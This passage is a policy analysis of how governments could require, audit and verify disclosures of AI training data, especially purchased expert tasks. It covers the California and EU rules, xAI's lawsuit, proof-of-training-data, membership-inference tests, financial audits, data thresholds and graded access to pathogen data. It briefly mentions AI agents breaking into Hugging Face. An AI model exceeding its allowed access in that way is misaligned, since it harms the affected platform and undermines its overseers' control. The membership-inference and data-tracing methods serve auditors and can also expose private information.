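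The California disclosures are no more specific. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in less than a page. It mentions data from "human trainers and researchers" and gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes Anthropic's figure of "billions of tokens", although the company ticked "more than 10 trillion" on the European form for Opus 5. Anthropic's California disclosure mentions data-labeling services but, according to Johnston, leaves out the books the company bought and scanned. The European form names the books but not the labeling services.

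Johnston still considers Anthropic's disclosure perhaps the best among its peers. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, is clearer on one point, since its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) separates the datasets it commissioned from those it generated with AI models, though it lists both as proprietary data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other companies to model their disclosures on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which would make vague answers the norm.

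Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more of this subject than either law. It checks whether developers disclose the sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who made it, and how those workers are treated. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can evidently disclose far more than most do, though IBM has less to lose than a developer competing to build the best model. The 2025 edition came out before most of the European forms, so it does not measure the effect of enforcement.

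### Bills in Congress and rules elsewhere

Federal bills on training data have mostly been written for copyright owners. In April 2024, then-Representative Adam Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. It would have required developers to send the Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a system, or pay a penalty of at least $5,000. A legal memo commissioned as training data is usually copyrighted, so the bill, read literally, would have covered it, but developers would not have had to disclose its price or its author's qualifications. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records if they believed in good faith that the developer had trained on their work. Lawyers who write for a data vendor have usually signed away their rights, so most could not use the subpoena.

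An OpenAI representative told California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether a training dataset includes their works, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 would have let the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards for training data. That would have been a better starting point for covering expert work, because the agency could have added questions without a new law. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring developers to report purchases of biology tasks as a precaution against catastrophic risk, though AB 2013 might survive because it is a consumer law.

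China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer to covering expert data. When inspectors ask, companies that offer generative AI to the public must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and the rules for labeling it. Those rules could well include the scoring guides that experts write. Chinese regulators could therefore ask Moonshot how many tasks it has bought from American vendors. They must keep commercial secrets confidential, and everyone else has to rely on estimates from unnamed insiders. South Korea's AI Basic Act is narrower and requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, such as systems used in hiring or medicine, to be ready to outline the training data they used.

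### Trade secrets and confidential reports

Developers object that detailed disclosures would help their competitors. xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before the law took effect and asked the court to suspend it. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. Rivals that learned what xAI had bought could buy the same data. xAI also contends that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak against its will, and is too vague to follow.

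One of xAI's examples closely resembles the contract lawyer's work. A developer might assemble briefs on common legal questions, and its model would do better than rivals without that material. xAI told the court that the difference between one company's model and another's "depends in large part on the unique data it has acquired". This claim supports the view that data distinguishes the best models, but xAI had a legal reason to stress the value of its data and offered an illustration instead of test results.

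In March 2026 the judge refused xAI's request to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had also weakened its case by posting a short disclosure that, it told the court, revealed no trade secrets. The main dispute is over how much more the state could demand. California says it wants only high-level facts about a product, which would help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from.

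An appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the court's decision could undermine other disclosure laws even if xAI loses.

A group of AI researchers and two advocacy organizations support California in the appeal. Their brief, summarized in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), warns that benchmark contamination, in which a model trains on the questions later used to test it, can go undetected when training data is undisclosed. The concern applies to expert data because a developer can raise its model's score by buying tasks that closely resemble a test, without improving the model as much at other work. General descriptions like those OpenAI and Anthropic have published would not reveal such purchases.

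A regulator could avoid most of the trade-secret problem by receiving the details in confidence, as the AI Office can under Annex XI. xAI's main complaint is that AB 2013 gives competitors a guide to its methods, which a confidential report would not do. Confidentiality would also change the property argument, because a government that discloses trade secrets it promised to protect could owe compensation. The Supreme Court held this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case that xAI cites, which treated a pesticide maker's trade secrets as property.

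Sealed reports also carry risks. A file showing what every large developer had ordered would attract thieves. The hackers who broke into Mercor, a single vendor, tried to sell its data for $1 million. Sealing the reports would also keep them from the public, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need more information about these systems to make decisions as consumers and citizens. A newspaper, for example, could not use a sealed report to look for evidence of copying. But a regulator deciding which models to examine needs to know the volume and field of the expert data more than the public does. Officials could publish industry totals, as statistical agencies do with company returns, but with only about five large buyers, a total would help each of them estimate what the others had spent.

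## Whether regulators could audit training data or set a data threshold

Confidential reports on training data would help a regulator only if officials could check them. An auditor would have to find out whether a developer had listed all its data and whether the listed data went into the model. Technical tests can partly show both for ordinary text, but invoices and payrolls are currently more useful for expert training tasks.

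### Reports to a government auditor

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that developers and data vendors disclose their datasets to a government auditor, with details of sources, composition and filtering. The auditor could then compare what vendors sold with what developers reported buying. The duty would apply only above a "monetary threshold", but they give no figure and don't say which costs would count.

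They also suggest marking dangerous material with canary tokens, random strings that would not otherwise appear in any document. Whoever produced the material would register its string with the regulator, which would share it privately with developers. Developers would then have to search their training data for the string and remove any document containing it. This would suit a laboratory that wanted to keep its results out of AI models, but not a vendor whose memos are meant for training.

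Their plan starts with canary tokens, then adds reports and customer checks by vendors. It would later require filtering and security measures, such as encryption and access controls, only if necessary. That order looks risky after the Mercor breach, because developers and vendors would prepare their most valuable data for an auditor before the law required them to secure it.

More recent proposals focus on record-keeping. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would have developers log the source, license and version of each part of the training data, along with who approved any exceptions. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds a digital signature that ties such records to the exact file of the released model. The signature shows that the developer issued the records for this model and has not altered them since, but the records could still be false.

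### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a way to test such claims. They call it proof-of-training-data, although it provides statistical evidence and not a mathematical proof. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer computes a short code, called a hash, from each item of data. It combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads the data.
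2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Most developers already do this.
3. Afterward, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting parameters and the data order. Changing even one character of the data would have produced a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily invent a false dataset later that fits the checkpoints.
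5. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a small sample of the data. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. If the developer used a batch when it said it did, the improvement shows up at the next checkpoint.
6. The verifier looks for stretches of training in which the parameters changed by a suspicious amount. It repeats the training for those stretches and checks that the result is nearly the same.

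Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests, not counting repeated training, would use 1.3 percent of the original training compute with a 1 percent sample of the data. For a model at the European threshold, that would be 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as it took to train Instella-MoE. Repeating part of the training would take additional compute and require similar hardware. In their main experiment, on a small GPT-2 model, the checkpoints divided training into 18 stretches, so repeating one would take nearly 6 percent of the original compute.

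The sample can show that the developer used the data it listed, but not that it used nothing else, because the verifier cannot test documents it doesn't have. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal large undisclosed additions but may miss small ones. The 100,000 expert tasks bought in the last section's example made up only about 0.003 percent of the developer's text. If the developer used them as demonstrations in a separate stage, they would be a much larger share of that stage, and a verifier who knew about the stage could check it.

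Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model generates its own attempts during training, so the developer cannot fix the data and its order in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply. The method therefore works best for public text and worst for the training tasks on which developers spend so much.

The verifier also has to see the developer's data and parameters. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could remove that need. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using these proofs to show which data a developer used in fine-tuning. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as far harder than proofs that a finished model produced a particular output, and the work is still at the prototype stage. Even a perfect proof would not show who wrote a memo in the training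 data or what it cost.

### Membership tests

A membership test checks a finished model for traces of a particular text. Many tests measure how well the model predicts the text, since training on a text usually improves the prediction. Researchers often rate these tests by AUC, the probability that a test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

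| How the model trained on the text | What the test measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, one pass, 1-billion-parameter model | Prediction, compared with 128 other models | 0.55 |
| Worked solutions, one pass | Prediction | 0.66 |
| Worked solutions, two passes | Prediction | 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning on the problems | Prediction | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on the problems | Similarity of repeated answers | 0.70 on average |

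The pre-training result comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 small models as comparisons for one of the strongest known membership inference tests, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Training 128 comparison models for one model at the European threshold would take about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is too much compute for any regulator to use on a routine check.

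In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using either worked solutions to imitate or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Prediction tests easily detected two passes over the solutions. They did no better than guessing after reinforcement learning, because the model had never trained on the reference solutions and so had not become better at predicting them. Its accuracy still changed, rising from 14 to 17 percent on the training problems and falling from 13 to 9 percent on similar problems it had not seen. A prediction test might therefore detect the contract lawyer's memo if the model had imitated it, but probably not if the memo had only been used to write a scoring guide.

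*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a different trace of training data. After reinforcement learning, a model's repeated answers to a problem from its training become more alike. A test based on this averaged 0.70 across eight models, compared with 0.42 to 0.60 for older methods. An auditor can run the test just by asking the model questions, but the experiments covered mathematics and logic, not professional work.

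An auditor may care more about whether a model trained on a collection than about any single text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a test that detected 14 percent of fine-tuning texts while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of others. At those rates, the test would flag about 14,000 of 100,000 memos if a model had trained on them and about 100 if it had not.

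That calculation depends on the rate of false alarms. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model, because they can't see how the same model would have behaved without the disputed text. Memos written later or about other disputes are not a fair comparison.

They recommend planting random markers instead. Suppose a vendor gives the lawyer's invented case a random nine-digit file number. An auditor could then rank all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model had not trained on the file, the chance that the real number would be among the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. This test is far more convincing than an ordinary membership test. However, a developer might remove the numbers while cleaning its data, and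 reinforcement learning would probably leave little trace of them.

### Matching reports to invoices and payrolls

A financial auditor could check purchases without examining a model. Suppose the developer in the last section's example reports all 60,000 of its law tasks but only 20,000 of its 40,000 biology tasks. The vendor's invoices would show the other 20,000, and the contract would show that the developer had exclusive rights to them.

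The auditor could also check payroll. If the vendor paid biologists for 400,000 hours and a task usually takes ten hours, the biologists probably wrote about 40,000 tasks. The auditor could also ask experts to classify a random sample of 200 tasks from the collection. This would usually give biology's share to within about 7 percentage points, enough to distinguish the true share, 40 percent, from the 25 percent implied by the developer's report.

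An invoice for data doesn't show which model the developer trained on it. To trace a purchase from the invoice to a dataset version and then to a training run, an auditor would need logs like those proposed in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Financial records also omit data that developers get for free, such as users' chats. Foreign vendors may refuse to share their records, but the developer's own accounts would still show what it paid them.

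Auditors need the authority to choose what they examine. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An audit of expert data under similar terms might never examine the biology tasks.

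Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could compensate for limited access to a model with more queries or computing power. They largely could when measuring whether a simple model treated two groups differently. But access to the model's internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A regulator that suspected false reporting would therefore have good reason to demand such access, although neither experiment involved identifying training data.

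*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several levels of assurance for outside audits. A regulator could take the same approach to data, running basic checks on every large developer's accounts and seeking access to datasets and models only when the accounts don't match.

### Designing a data threshold

An audit still needs a rule for deciding which developers must report. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that restricting compute may not keep powerful AI from spreading and suggests several other things to regulate, including data. A data threshold could apply alongside a compute threshold, so that developers who exceed either would have to report.

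The table tests four possible thresholds, with invented cutoffs, on cases that would be hard to classify. It assumes that a task takes ten hours to write.

| Case | $100 million a year on expert data | 1 million paid expert hours a year | 100,000 training tasks | 1,000 items in a sensitive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in-house experts, each working 2,000 hours a year at $90 an hour | Covered if wages count | Covered | Covered | Depends on the field |
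| 3.65 million corrections from users of a free chatbot | Missed | Missed | Covered only if turned into tasks | Covered only if sorted by field |
| 1.2 million hours of work bought from a vendor that pays $30 an hour | Missed | Covered | Covered | Depends on the field |
| 120,000 tasks sold to four developers at $250 a task each | Missed | Covered if each buyer counts all the hours | Covered | Depends on the field |
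| 2,000 excellent tasks at $2,000 each | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered if the field is listed |

Spending is the easiest measure to audit but depends heavily on wages and contract terms. If the vendor in the third case pays two-thirds of its revenue to workers, the developer pays the vendor about $54 million. At $90 an hour, the same work would cost $162 million and put the developer over the threshold. In the fourth case, each developer pays $30 million but has as much data as one that paid $120 million for exclusive rights.

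A threshold measured in hours of work would avoid the problem of wages, but it would count an hour from a leading virologist the same as an hour from a student. The law would also have to make each buyer of a shared dataset count all the work that went into it. If buyers could divide that work among themselves, a vendor could bring every customer below the threshold by selling the same tasks to more customers.

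A task count covers the most cases in the table, but "task" is hard to define. A developer could combine ten short assignments into one long project, or use a model to turn one expert's task into fifty variations. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much of a task a person must write for it to qualify as human-made.

Yearly totals also miss data that developers reuse from earlier years. A company might spend $90 million a year on expert work and train its next model on five years of purchases, worth $450 million. A better measure would count all the data used to train a model, regardless of when the developer acquired it. That would require good records, which developers may not have for older data.

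None of the four measures works well for users' chats. A 2026 bill summarized by Alston Privacy would require disclosures about a foundation model, including its training data, if the model had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, posed significant risks, or took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill exempts fully open-source models.

Small, valuable datasets, such as the 1,928 tasks Mercor used to improve a Qwen model, are the hardest case. A general threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many ordinary companies.

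A threshold for sensitive fields could be much lower because it would apply to less work. The hypothetical fine-tuning team described earlier, whose model was dangerously good at hacking, spent $5 million a year on data, enough for 2,500 tasks at $2,000 each. A threshold of 1,000 hacking tasks would cover this team, which no compute, revenue or research-spending trigger covered. It would also cover many companies that build defensive security tools, so requiring a report would be more reasonable than banning the purchase.

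A general data threshold could cover some developers that compute thresholds miss, such as the hypothetical expert-rich developer, but it would not show that their models were dangerous or even capable. Spending is probably the best measure to start with for such a threshold because auditors can check it. Reports could then list hours and tasks by field.

### Graded access to dangerous biological data

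Biologists and lawyers have developed a more detailed proposal for controlling data in one sensitive field. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) divide new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each kind might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities.

| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
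| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Verification of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or escape immunity | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Virus variants with such traits enhanced, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

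For data at the two highest levels, researchers would run their code inside a trusted research environment instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before they left the environment. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to decide which viruses, kinds of data and quantities belonged at each level. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers could appeal decisions and would get an answer by a guaranteed deadline.

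There is more direct evidence that data matters in biology than in most professional work. When developers left certain viruses out of the training data for two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Evo 2 got better at predicting the sequences of human viruses after researchers trained it further on data from human viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn dangerous abilities from less sensitive data, and that the levels would then need to be revised.

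The plan doesn't restrict existing data, much of which is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall such data once it is on the open web. A proposal from the biosecurity group NTI|bio, described in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), would control access to biological AI tools themselves, which could help with models trained on older data.

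Controls could also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists published the virus's genome on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine makers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a committee would have had to recognize the danger within days. An automatic exemption for a new outbreak would be faster, though it would release data when misuse might be most dangerous.

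Graded access already works for medical data in All of Us, a federal health research program with more than 750,000 participants. Researchers can see summary data after accepting an online agreement. To study individual records, they need a verified institution, ethics training and a signed contract, and they cannot download the data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes that Congress fund a pilot to extend this approach to other federal biological data, including data on pathogens.

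Neither plan is designed for expert training tasks. Bloomfield and colleagues mostly list laboratory data, such as genetic sequences and measurements of how viruses behave. Many of the 40,000 biology tasks in the earlier example would therefore fall into level 0, even if they taught a model to solve practical laboratory problems. A board could add such tasks to the higher levels, but it would then be restricting written advice as well as measurements, and free speech law might limit those restrictions. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described the data levels as a proposal.

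### Costs to developers, vendors and workers

The options would place very different burdens on the people and companies involved.

| Option | Developers | Vendors | Privacy of workers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to an auditor | Staff time; risk that trade secrets leak | The same, with fewer staff to do the work | Little effect if reports omit names |
| Proof of training data | At least 1.3 percent more compute; access to data and parameters | Little | Verifiers may see personal details in the data |
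| Membership tests | Access to the model | Copies of the texts to test | Tests may reveal personal information |
| Financial audit | Access to contracts and accounts | Access to invoices and payrolls | Auditors may see individual pay and hours |
| Data threshold | Records of spending, hours or tasks | The same records for each customer | Possibly closer tracking of work |
| Graded access | Delays; work in a secure environment | Secure storage and user checks | Close monitoring of researchers |

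The largest developers could afford proof of training data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million in 2024, so the basic tests would have added roughly $6 million. The company would probably have worried more about exposing its data and parameters. Secure environments for graded access would be expensive if they had enough computing power to train AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help fund one that small laboratories could use.

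Workers have more to lose from audits of their hours. A contractor has already sued Mercor over alleged monitoring of workers' computers, and a threshold based on hours would give vendors another reason to track workers. Auditors could limit the intrusion by collecting totals for each field and checking a small sample of individual records under pseudonyms. The strictest biological controls would monitor researchers more closely, and could include recording how each person types and moves a cursor for months. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) warns that methods used to trace training data, such as membership tests, can also expose private information.

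Small vendors would find audits hardest to afford. A $200,000 audit would take 2.5 percent of yearly revenue for a vendor that brings in $8 million, but only about 0.01 percent for Mercor at its June 2026 rate. About five developers do most of the buying, so an auditor could find most small vendors' sales in those developers' accounts and visit a vendor only when the figures did not match.
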